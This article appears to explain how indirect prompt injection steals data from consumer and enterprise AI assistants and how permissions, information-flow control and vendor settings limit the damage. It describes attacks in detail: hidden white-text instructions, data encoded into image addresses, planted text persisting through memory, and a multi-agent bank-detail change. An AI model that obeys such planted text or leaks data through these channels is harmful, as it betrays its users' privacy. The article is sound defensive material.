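# Data theft by prompt injection in consumer and enterprise AI assistants: how permissions shape the risk

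## AI assistants, connected data and planted instructions

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a product built on a language model that answers requests using a person's or an organisation's data. It often also acts through tools such as web search or a mail program. To summarise mail, find a file or draft a reply, an assistant has to read text that other people wrote, and some of that text may come from an attacker. If an attacker writes an instruction into an email or a web page and the assistant acts on it, private data can reach the attacker without anyone guessing a password or breaking into a server. The security term for transferring private data to someone with no right to it is *exfiltration*.

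How much data an attacker can steal this way depends a good deal on which mailboxes and files the assistant has permission to open and which outside destinations it has permission to contact. Individuals set those permissions for the assistants they connect to their own accounts, while in companies an administrator sets most of them.

### How an assistant puts its input together

A language model takes in text and produces text. It has no built-in access to a user's mail, and it retains nothing between conversations unless the product around it stores something. The product therefore has to collect the relevant material and supply it to the model with the question. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, looks up mail, chats and documents related to the user's request, adds what it finds to the request, and sends everything to the model,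 as Microsoft explains in its architecture documentation. Microsoft calls this lookup *grounding*. Copilot can also use the web and files that the user attaches, according to Microsoft's support pages.

An assistant reaches material in other services through a *connector*, a link that lets it read or act in, for example, a Gmail mailbox or a Dropbox folder. Many connectors, including those covered by OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026), can both retrieve information and write back to the connected service. Assistants also draw on *assistant memory*, the facts or instructions that they store about a user and apply in later conversations. Information from one source can pass into another. According to OpenAI's help pages, if a ChatGPT user has memory switched on, information from a connected Google account may help to personalise later answers.

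The model receives its input as one long text. The developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*) usually come first, followed by the user's words, retrieved documents, tool results and any stored memories. Developers tag each piece to show where it came from. They also train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's words, and to use text from tools as information without following any instructions in it.

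The tags do not work reliably. To find out why, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to identify the tag. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probes gave an average probability of 85% that the text was its reasoning when the tags were correct, and 83% when there were no tags. The figure was still 85% when the whole conversation was inside tags meant for the user's words, so the style of the text had overridden its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where the probes measured least role confusion and 70% where they measured most. Probes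 need access to a model's internals, so these results are evidence about a mechanism in open models, not a failure rate for any assistant on sale.

Developers can mark outside text more heavily than with a tag. Microsoft (2025) describes a technique called Spotlighting, which surrounds the text with random delimiters, inserts a special symbol between its words, or encodes all of it. The model is also told not to follow any instructions in the marked text. Microsoft classes this as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to work but cannot guarantee to stop it. The underlying problem is that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI.

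### Indirect prompt injection

In *indirect prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in content that an assistant reads while serving its user, such as an email, a shared document, a web page, an image or a tool's output. Attackers sometimes hide the text, for instance in white letters on a white background, but they need no special format and can use a plain text file.

Indirect prompt injection differs from *jailbreaking*, in which a user attacks the product they are using by typing a prompt meant to get forbidden output. In an indirect injection, the user has done nothing wrong and is often the one harmed. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as going from attacker to victim, and adds that one poisoned page can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that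 developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the whole subject because they think the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses its maker.

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Both attacks exploit a system that mixes commands with data, but Brodt and colleagues think the comparison understates the consequences of prompt injection. SQL injection mostly stays within a database, whereas a planted instruction can exploit whatever permissions and tools the assistant has.

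*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced and named indirect prompt injection, and tested it on two kinds of target. The first was mock assistants built on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, fetching web pages, reading and sending email, looking up an address book and keeping notes. The second was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser.

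One planted instruction told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name, without specifying how. The researchers played the user and asked about the weather. The chatbot asked what the user did for a living, was told they were a journalist, obtained a name, and then offered a link whose address ended with the letters of that name. In the mock assistants, one planted text caused the assistant to save it to memory, and it took effect again in a new session when the user asked about the previous conversation. Another made the assistant send it to the contacts in the address book.

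Greshake and colleagues also noticed that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but let the same kind of text through when it came from a web page. Its filter checked what the user typed, but the attacker's text was in the page. All of these were demonstrations, and the mock assistants ran on prepared content, so they showed that the route existed but not how reliably it worked.

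### How a detail leaves inside an image address

The user had to click the link in that test, but an image can load without a click. Assistants often write their answers in a simple formatting notation that represents an image by its web address, and the user's browser fetches the image from that address to display it. The request includes the full address, which the server usually logs, so whoever controls the wording of the address can use it to carry a message.

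Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise today's three emails. Her dentist confirms an appointment on Tuesday at 15:30, and a colleague proposes lunch. The third email is from a stranger and looks like a newsletter. It contains an instruction, in white text, for any program that summarises the mailbox to end the summary with a small picture from the stranger's server and to add the time of any appointment to the picture's address.

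The assistant fetches the three messages and joins them to Maria's ordinary, one-sentence request. The model may ignore the stranger's line. If it treats the line as part of the task, it writes a good summary and adds an image below it whose address ends in "tuesday-1530". Maria's browser requests the image without any further action from her. The stranger's server returns a transparent dot and logs the address, which contains the time of her appointment.

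Bing Chat had this weakness in 2023, as security researcher Johann Rehberger described in *Bing Chat*, on his blog Embrace The Red. He showed that instructions planted in a comment or an advertisement on a web page could make the chatbot summarise the page and the conversation, add any passwords it found there, encode the result and attach it to an image address. The chatbot came under the control of the planted text at once, but the image appeared only after two more turns of conversation because the text included an instruction to wait.

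Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. His 2023 account dates the repair to 15 June, but a 2026 post on the same blog, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, dates it to May. As far as he could tell from outside, Microsoft had restricted images to an *allowlist* (a list of the only destinations or actions that a system permits) containing a handful of its own domains. At about the same time, Roman Samoilenko found that images could carry chat data out of ChatGPT. Willison (2023) noted the finding that April in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* and later added that mitigation had not begun until December.

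Rehberger could take data only from the open page and the conversation, because Bing Chat could read nothing else in his test. The same flaw in an assistant connected to a mailbox would have put the emails at risk too.

Vendors have since tightened the rules for images. OpenAI explains in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) that ChatGPT now fetches an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. For other addresses, it tries a different site or shows the user a warning. An address newly created to hold Maria's appointment would fail this check. OpenAI chose this over a list of reputable sites partly because many reputable sites redirect visitors, and an attacker can use those redirects to send a request elsewhere. The safeguard covers only data inside web addresses,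 so other ways of sending data out need other defences.

### The three conditions for theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a short test for whether an assistant is open to this kind of theft. The assistant must have access to private data, read content that an attacker could have written, and have some way to communicate outward. Maria's assistant met all three conditions. It could read the dentist's message, which contained the appointment, and the stranger's message, which contained the instruction, and her browser sent the appointment details out when it loaded the image. The theft would have failed if any one of these had been missing.

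The three conditions are hard to separate in practice. A mailbox alone meets two of them, because it holds private messages and anyone can send to it. Rehberger makes the same point about Microsoft 365 Copilot in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, on Embrace The Red, and concludes that outward communication is the only condition a vendor can realistically control. Willison lists more than a dozen products with such flaws between 2023 and 2025, and says vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route that let data out.

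There are many *outbound channels*, or routes by which an assistant or its display can send data outside. Microsoft's 2025 account lists images, links that the user clicks, and tools that can write somewhere public, such as an open code repository. It also includes covert channels, in which an attacker learns one bit of information by observing whether the assistant used a certain tool. Closing the image route therefore removes an easy and common method but leaves slower or more awkward ones. The three conditions also don't show how often a theft will succeed, because a model may disregard the planted text.

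Channels also differ in what the victim must do. A *zero-click* attack requires only ordinary use of the assistant, as with Maria's summary or with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. In one of Rehberger's demonstrations, the user only opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot, and the contents of an email leaked through a web font that the answer loaded. A *one-click* attack requires the victim to follow a link, either at the end of the attack, as in the 2023 test with the journalist's name, or at the start. Ullrich (2026), on the SANS Internet Storm Center's podcast, discussed a newly patched Copilot flaw in which a link filled in the user's prompt with the attacker's words.

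### Consumer and enterprise assistants

The three conditions apply to every assistant, but different people control them. The user of a *consumer assistant* controls the account, the connections and the settings, and the data is mostly their own. For example, someone can link a Gmail account to a personal ChatGPT account, and later unlink it, without anyone else's approval.

An organisation deploys an *enterprise assistant* over its own data, and an administrator controls the settings. The data sits in a *tenant*, the organisation's separate space within a cloud service that many customers share. *Tenant isolation* stops one customer from reading another's data. It does not by itself prevent a theft like Maria's, in which the assistant reads only data inside the tenant and that data then leaves through the display.

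Administrators can open or close a route to connected data for the whole workforce at once, but employees keep some control. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner must first enable a connector for the organisation, and each employee then signs in to it separately, according to Anthropic's help pages. A newer option, which Anthropic describes as central provisioning, lets owners skip the separate sign-in and give employees the connector at their first login, according to their groups and roles. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces decide by role who may use each connected app. In Copilot, employees can turn off access to work data for a given task, although it is on by default for those with the full licence.

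Within the tenant, an assistant such as Copilot works under *delegated permission*, which means it can reach whatever its user can reach, within the scope granted. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot never shows users data they could not already open. This protects employees' files from their colleagues' assistants. It gives less protection against a planted instruction, because the outsider who wrote it has no rights in the tenant, but the assistant that reads it may act on it with the employee's rights. The permission check passes because the employee is allowed to open the file. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. The loss can extend to anything the employee can reach, which is often more than the job requires. When files or sites are open to more people in an organisation than need them, this is usually called *oversharing*.

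Some use falls between the two kinds, as when an employee does office work with a personal assistant account. The organisation owns the data, but the employee grants the access and chooses the settings. The employer's administrator cannot manage that account, so any restriction has to be applied where the data is held. Anthropic lets the owners of an Enterprise organisation block services on the organisation's verified domains from being connected to Claude accounts outside it. The block applies only to connectors, so an employee can still upload a file by hand.

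## What permissions can guarantee in theory

### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem got its name in 1988, when Norm Hardy published *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

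The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right for the customer. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. Checking file names against a list of protected files would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files, the list would have needed updating with each new one, and some people had good reason to write there. Hardy's solution was a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but could not make the compiler write to the billing file because they had no capability for that file.

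Suppose a company gives an assistant to its payroll and sales staff. If the assistant runs under one company account with broad access, a salesperson can use it to get the salary file, which he could not open himself. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) describes this risk and recommends credentials that carry only the user's own rights. With those credentials, the salesperson's assistant cannot open the salary file, whatever instructions he types or an attacker plants in his email.

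Priya's assistant can still open it, because Priya can, and the permission check passes even if the request came from an outsider's email.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a way of bypassing authorization. The assistant has permission to read an email as data, but text planted in the email uses the user's authority to give orders. The damage therefore depends on how much authority the assistant holds at that moment, and hardly at all on how clever the text is. Ordinary credentials don't help, because permission to send email does not specify the task or the recipient. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorized.

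Capabilities solve only part of the problem for assistants. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran AI agents on a small operating-system kernel that let each agent call only the functions for which it held a capability. The kernel blocked every other call. The attacks that still succeeded used only functions that the user's task needed, and about half of them used the function for sending money. The agent had that function so it could pay a bill, and the planted text supplied a different recipient. In Hardy's example, the customer would have handed over a capability along with the request it was for. An assistant, however, receives the user's request and the attacker's text together, and it can use the user's capabilities to follow either one.

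### Inherently confusable deputies

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that nobody can repair a language model the way programmers can repair a conventional confused deputy. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database never runs a user's input as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. It doesn't handle commands separately from other text, so the same defence can't work. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

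*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) similarly concludes that training can lower the success rate of attacks but offers no guarantee against an attacker who is free to choose the text.

These arguments concern only the model, and David C says only that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. Neither argument rules out guarantees from ordinary code around the model, and both sources recommend using such code. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Priya's assistant would lose access to the salary file as soon as it read the stranger's email. It would also be unable to answer a stranger's legitimate question from company files, which Priya may have wanted it to do.

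### A simple model of exposure

Permissions, model training and controls on outbound channels reduce different parts of the risk. A rough formula separates them:

**Expected loss per task = P(planted text is read) × P(model obeys) × P(outbound channel is open) × data reachable**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one task in 10,000 brings planted text into the assistant's input, the model follows such text 2% of the time, and a usable channel is open half the time. That gives 0.0001 × 0.02 × 0.5, or one leak per million tasks. The expected loss is then at most 0.005 records per task if the assistant can reach 5,000 records, and at most 0.1 if it can reach 100,000. These are upper bounds because they assume that a leak takes every reachable record. A real attacker gets only what the assistant retrieves and the channel can carry, which may be a single appointment in an image URL.

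If the employer cuts the assistant's reach from 100,000 records to 10,000, the expected loss falls from 0.1 records to 0.01. The chance of a leak is still one in a million. To lower that chance, the employer has to keep planted text out, use a model that obeys it less often, or close channels.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of tasks. At these invented rates, one person who gives an assistant 20 tasks a day would wait about 137 years for a leak, on average, while a company with 10,000 such employees would wait five days.

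Multiplying averages like this is correct only if the four factors are independent, and attackers have reason to make them dependent. Suppose nine in ten employees can each reach 1,000 records and the tenth can reach 41,000, for an average of 5,000. If planted emails are spread evenly across employees, the expected loss is 0.005 records per task, as before. If an attacker sends the same number of emails only to the employees with the most access, the expected loss rises to 0.041, about eight times as much. An attacker who knows that a product loads outside images will also write instructions that use images, so the channel will usually be open when the model follows them.

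Attackers can also try again, which is why Surapani and colleagues consider a residual failure rate of a few percent acceptable for content quality but not for irreversible actions. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Wording that works on one copy of a model will probably work on others, so a company might see no leaks for months and then many in a day.

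Settings can also link the factors. Disconnecting a mailbox cuts off the assistant's access to both strangers' text and private records, so it reduces both the chance and the size of a leak. Removing access to an archive that no outsider can write to reduces only the size. I would therefore use the formula to work out which factors a control changes, not to forecast losses.

### Which flows each boundary blocks

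The table shows what four common boundaries block when they work as designed. The first three flow columns cover data reaching the assistant, and the last covers data leaving it.

| Boundary | Between tenants | Between users in a tenant | Between tasks of one user | From the assistant outward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant isolation | Blocks | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Assistant limited to its user's rights | Blocks where the user has no rights | Blocks, except for files open to the user | No effect | No effect |
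| Access limited to the current task | Blocks what the task does not need | Blocks what the task does not need | Blocks what the task does not need | Blocks only if the task needs no outbound tool |
| Allowlist or approval for outbound channels | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocks on the channels it covers |

Neither of the first two boundaries would stop the theft of the salary file through Priya's assistant.

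People tend to overlook the risk of data leaking between one user's tasks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who authorises an agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The agent also holds a private reset code from another task, and a planted instruction tells it to include the code in its reply. Alice is allowed to see both the calendar and the code, and she has approved replies to strangers, so checking her access rights or the agent's general permission to reply would not stop the leak. Limiting the agent to the data needed for meeting replies would stop it. Assistant memory makes that limit harder to keep because it is meant to carry information between tasks.

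According to OpenAI's guide, responsibility for tenant isolation often shifts to the provider when the provider runs the agent platform. The customer still decides which data the agent may access, what authority it has and when it needs approval. The guide also warns against relying too much on approval. If an agent reads customer records and drafts a reply, a person can stop the reply, but the agent has already read the records and may have other ways to send the data.

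### Information-flow control

The boundaries in the table mostly check one action at a time. A user may be allowed to read a sensitive file and to send an email, but reading the file and then sending an email can leak the file. *Information-flow control* addresses this by tracking where data came from and who may see it, and blocking transfers that break rules based on this information. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the approach to Denning's 1976 work.

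*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) defines labels for each piece of data an agent handles. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

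Before a tool call runs, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. *Flowsh* (2026) reviews two basic policies. The integrity policy permits an action only if the model's decision to take it rests entirely on trusted input. The confidentiality policy permits data to leave only if every recipient may read it. A system can require each transfer to satisfy at least one of these policies. Private data can then go to someone who isn't on the list of readers only if no untrusted input influenced the decision to send it, which is the property that matters most for preventing data theft.

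Suppose Priya asks her assistant to send a salary summary to an outside auditor who is not on the list of readers. The assistant has read only her request and trusted company files, so the integrity check passes and the summary goes out. If it had first read a stranger's email, its context would be untrusted, and it could send the summary only to people on the list. If the model then obeyed an instruction in that email to send the summary to the stranger, the message would fail both checks and be blocked. However, the checks would also block a legitimate request from Priya to read the auditor's email and send whatever the auditor needs. Research systems such as CaMeL and FIDES block fewer legitimate requests by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions.

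A stricter property, *noninterference*, would require that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data, whatever the attacker sends. Dongol points out that this would rule out Alice's calendar replies, which she wants. He therefore compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and controls but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can learn from it only what they could also learn from the reference agent. Sending the calendar meets this standard because a genuine meeting request would also have obtained it, but sending the reset code does not.

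Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that a simple control achieves this. By the time the agent first reads untrusted content, the control has permanently revoked every tool that a planted instruction could use. Even if the model follows every planted instruction, the attacker gains nothing beyond what the plan already disclosed.

The theorem holds only if each planted instruction triggers a single call and the timing of the model's compliance does not depend on the secrets or on what the controls allow. It covers only agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, which excludes the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each call after seeing the last result. The control would also stop an agent from replying to an email after reading it, even if that is its task. Dongol notes that a control that denied every call would be relatively secure, so developers have to check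 separately that the agent can still do its job.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of noninterference for every program in a small language for writing agents, including agents that generate and run their own code. The paper warns that such guarantees hold only for the parts of a system that are tracked. If a system automatically retries actions that a policy blocks, and the retry loop is not tracked, whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it.

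The initial labels must also be correct. If someone has left a salary file open to the whole company, a label based on its permissions will list the whole company as readers. Information-flow control, though mathematically sound, will then let the assistant send the file to any employee.

### The Rule of Two

Information-flow control can require developers to rebuild an assistant. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rougher rule that they can apply to a design on paper. Until research can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within a session:

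- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

The rule builds on the three conditions for theft that Willison described, and adds "change state" to cover harm such as unwanted changes to a system. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed that addition. He objected that Meta's diagram marked as "safe" the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state, although that pair can do harm without private data. Meta's researchers agreed and revised the diagram, describing the rule as a minimum standard.

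A more basic objection is that useful assistants often need all three properties. Meta's example is Email-Bot, which summarises new mail from anyone, reads the rest of the inbox and sends replies. Meta suggests several ways to remove one property. Email-Bot could process mail only from trusted senders, though an attacker may take over a trusted account. It could run without private data, as in a test environment, but then it could not manage a real inbox. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

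If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not act without supervision, such as human approval. It admits that the rule poorly fits some highly sought-after uses, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Under the rule, a general email assistant would therefore often have to ask for approval, and Meta warns that users may confirm a request without reading it.

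How precisely the system records the user's approval also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but the system records only that the agent may send one message. A planted instruction makes the agent send her private data instead, which uses up the permission, so her own reply never goes out. If the system ties approval to the exact message and recipient, it blocks any other message.

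The rule also applies to one session at a time, but memory can carry planted text into a later session with different permissions. Teams of agents raise a similar problem. Alhindi built a team of five agents that processed a company's invoices, and each agent followed the Rule of Two on its own. The agent that read suppliers' emails could not make payments or change bank details, but it could pass text to agents that could. Alhindi planted a note in an invoice email asking for a supplier's bank account to be changed. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and that agent changed the account in 7.

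Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. This worked because the team needed only a few fixed fields from each email. An assistant that has to summarise a customer's message needs the text itself, so its developer would have to remove its access to private data or its ability to act instead.

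## Access controls as the vendors document them

Most people and companies use the settings that come with an assistant because they can't rebuild it around information-flow control. Some settings limit which data the assistant can reach, and others limit what it can send out. Logs only record what happened, so they change none of the factors in the formula above, but they can help an investigator work out what an attacker took.

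### Microsoft 365 Copilot

By default, Copilot works under the signed-in employee's delegated permission. Copilot runs inside what Microsoft calls its service boundary, which also contains each customer's tenant, but Microsoft stresses that this does not let Copilot see the whole tenant. According to Microsoft's training material, the same limit applies to the index that Copilot searches. Gemini in Google Workspace follows the same basic rule.

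When a company switches on Copilot, the assistant inherits whatever sharing settings employees have left on files and sites over the years. Microsoft therefore tells customers to set permissions correctly in services such as SharePoint, its file-sharing platform, including permissions for people in other organisations who use shared Teams channels. Microsoft also promises that prompts, retrieved data and responses stay within the service boundary. That promise covers Microsoft's handling of the data and would not by itself stop a theft like Maria's.

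Companies can limit what Copilot can reach with *sensitivity labels*, tags such as "General" or "Confidential" that they attach to files and emails. A label can also encrypt the content. According to Microsoft, Copilot then returns data from it only if the user has two usage rights, VIEW and EXTRACT. VIEW lets a person open the file, and EXTRACT lets them copy from it. Unlike ordinary file permissions, these rights can separate what a user can read from what Copilot can quote. If a company gave Priya, the payroll employee, only the VIEW right to the salary file, she could still read it on her screen, but Copilot could not quote it, whether she or an attacker wrote the instruction.

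Microsoft lists several exceptions. Copilot can still return a document's content if someone restricts the document separately from its label and grants VIEW but not EXTRACT, for example by applying Office's own restrictions to a document labelled "General". Copilot Chat also does not recognise labels or encryption on data from outside services that arrives through plugins and Microsoft's Graph Connector, although Microsoft expects this to matter only occasionally.

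An administrator can write a *data loss prevention* (DLP) rule that excludes every email, Office file and PDF with a given label from Copilot's processing, without needing to encrypt them. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a small test of such a rule. The author sent a message about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential, and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content, so the rule did not hide the message's existence.

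Administrators can also hide whole SharePoint sites from Copilot with Restricted Content Discovery, which comes with every Copilot licence. Collab365's *Purview labels can now block Copilot file analysis* describes a further option that Microsoft planned for mid-2026, a label setting that stops Copilot from analysing a file. Users may blame the resulting refusal on a bad prompt or a licence problem.

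All of these controls limit what data the assistant can reach, but none closes a channel for sending data out. All but the basic permission check depend on someone at the company labelling files, writing rules or choosing sites to hide.

### ChatGPT and Claude for organisations

ChatGPT reaches company data through connectors, which OpenAI calls apps and packages in plugins. Suppose Priya wants ChatGPT Enterprise to read her Outlook mail. A ChatGPT workspace administrator must first make the Outlook app available to her role and switch on the action that reads messages. Some actions also need a permission that only an administrator of Entra, Microsoft's identity service, can grant for the organisation. Priya then signs in with her own Microsoft account, and another setting controls whether ChatGPT asks her before it reads anything.

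Approval at one of these checks does not imply approval at another. Some also allow finer control than others. On Entra's confirmation screen, the administrator can only accept or cancel the whole request. OpenAI says that to withhold a permission an action requires, the company must first disable that action in ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's default app settings depend on the plan. A new Enterprise or Edu workspace starts with selected apps on, and other new apps are generally off until an administrator enables them. On Business, apps are on by default, and an administrator controls their availability for the whole workspace rather than by role. Actions that create or edit Google documents are off by default on Enterprise and Edu but on by default on Business. An organization that keeps the default settings therefore has a more exposed assistant on Business than on Enterprise or Edu.

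Where an app supports it, administrators can allow reading and block writing. Blocking writes limits outward communication as well as unwanted changes, because sending an email or posting a comment is a write action. Administrators can also choose what happens when an app gains new actions. "Disable new actions" applies only to actions added later and leaves existing ones as they are.

Enterprise administrators can exclude some content from an app that they have otherwise allowed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* date several of these controls to 16 October 2026, when OpenAI retired an older system in which administrators synchronised company files with ChatGPT. The new controls vary from service to service:

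- In Google Drive, administrators can block a whole shared drive but not a folder or a single file.
- In SharePoint, they can block site collections and exclude files with chosen sensitivity labels.
- In Teams, they can block a team and its channels, but not ordinary one-to-one or group chats.
- In Outlook, they can exclude labelled messages, but the control does not separately check labels inside attachments.

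An administrator could easily misread some of these settings. An explicitly empty list of allowed shared drives in Google Drive blocks all of them, but an empty list of allowed email domains lets employees connect accounts from any domain.

Most of these connections use the employee's own rights, but some newer features use shared ones. Since 29 September 2026, a team in ChatGPT Enterprise can use a connection that an administrator has set up, so members don't each have to sign in. The connected account then determines what a task can reach. ChatGPT in Slack and Teams channels also depends on the permissions of connected accounts, and everyone in the conversation can see its replies. These arrangements resemble the shared company account that Goel warned about. The risk depends on how much the account chosen by the administrator can access.

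Claude's Team and Enterprise plans have a similar sequence of approvals. Like Anthropic, OpenAI offers a block on connecting work services to outside accounts. If a company requests the block from OpenAI's support staff, employees with a company email address cannot make new connections between supported work apps and personal ChatGPT workspaces. Existing connections remain in place.

OpenAI records all app calls in a compliance log, and organisations can retrieve employees' conversations through a separate interface, but neither measure stops a data transfer.

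### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting meant mainly to limit ChatGPT's outward communication. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*, 2026). It later extended the setting to personal accounts, including free ones, and to self-serve Business accounts (Help Net Security, *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*).

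Lockdown Mode is meant to stop the last step of an attack, in which a network request carries data to the attacker, even if planted text has reached the model and the model has obeyed it. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT then browses only cached copies of web pages and may not show images in ordinary answers. It cannot download files for analysis, and deep research and agent mode are off. If Maria's assistant had worked this way, her browser would probably never have requested the stranger's picture, and the time of her dental appointment would have stayed in the summary. OpenAI, as quoted in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), describes these blocks as deterministic, which means that ordinary code enforces them whatever the model writes.

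Connected apps are harder to lock down. On personal and self-serve Business accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and write actions where these conflict with its protections. In a workspace managed by an organisation, it does not switch off every app, and the administrator has to decide which ones remain. OpenAI advises against allowing any action in an untrusted app, and against allowing write actions in a trusted app unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker could not see the result. An attacker could see a comment on a public project page, for example. OpenAI considers read actions in trusted apps a less risky route for data to leave, but notes that they can still supply the data an attacker wants.

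OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will prevent exfiltration. The mode does not affect ChatGPT's memory feature or network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On personal and self-serve accounts, the user can also turn it off for a single chat. A planted instruction could therefore, in principle, enter memory during a locked chat and take effect in a later, unlocked one, though ChatGPT prevents some sources and workflows from saving new memories.

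### Connecting a personal account

An individual connects a mailbox through a consent screen that lists *scopes*, named sets of permissions that an outside program requests from a service such as Google. For Gmail, ChatGPT requests the gmail.modify scope, which lets it read, compose and send email, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included*. The scope allows almost everything except permanently deleting email without first moving it to the trash. ChatGPT also requests read and write access to Google Calendar events, but read-only access to Google Contacts.

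Maria, who only wants summaries, would therefore authorise the assistant to access her whole mailbox and send email from it. Since 28 August 2026, paying users on supported plans can connect several Google accounts and use them in one conversation. If Maria connects both her work and personal accounts, an instruction in a personal email could direct the assistant to her work messages. Her employer's Google administrator could prevent this by not approving the scopes for the work account.

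ChatGPT applies its own permission setting on top of Google's. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists levels from "Always ask", which requires approval for reading as well as for changes, through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions". "Allow read actions" would let the assistant search Maria's mailbox freely but make it ask before sending a message. Personal users can sometimes choose "Always allow" on an approval card to stop seeing such requests. OpenAI does not offer this option to members of managed workspaces.

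Choosing a stricter level in ChatGPT does not withdraw the access Google has granted, so Maria would have to disconnect the account to do that. Disconnecting does not delete existing conversations or saved memories, which may contain details from her mail. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, with some exceptions, and users have to review saved memories themselves.

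Consumer assistants can also start work without a new request from the user. ChatGPT can run a task when a Gmail message arrives, with optional conditions on the sender or subject. An outsider could set off the task by sending a message that meets the conditions. If the task reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses until the user reviews it, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

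Since 25 August 2026, users of ChatGPT Work have been able to give the assistant access to some accounts without an app, by signing in to websites in a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI says that the model never sees the password. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the browser stays signed in afterwards. An attacker who planted an instruction would therefore need the open session, not the password.

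### Personal agents

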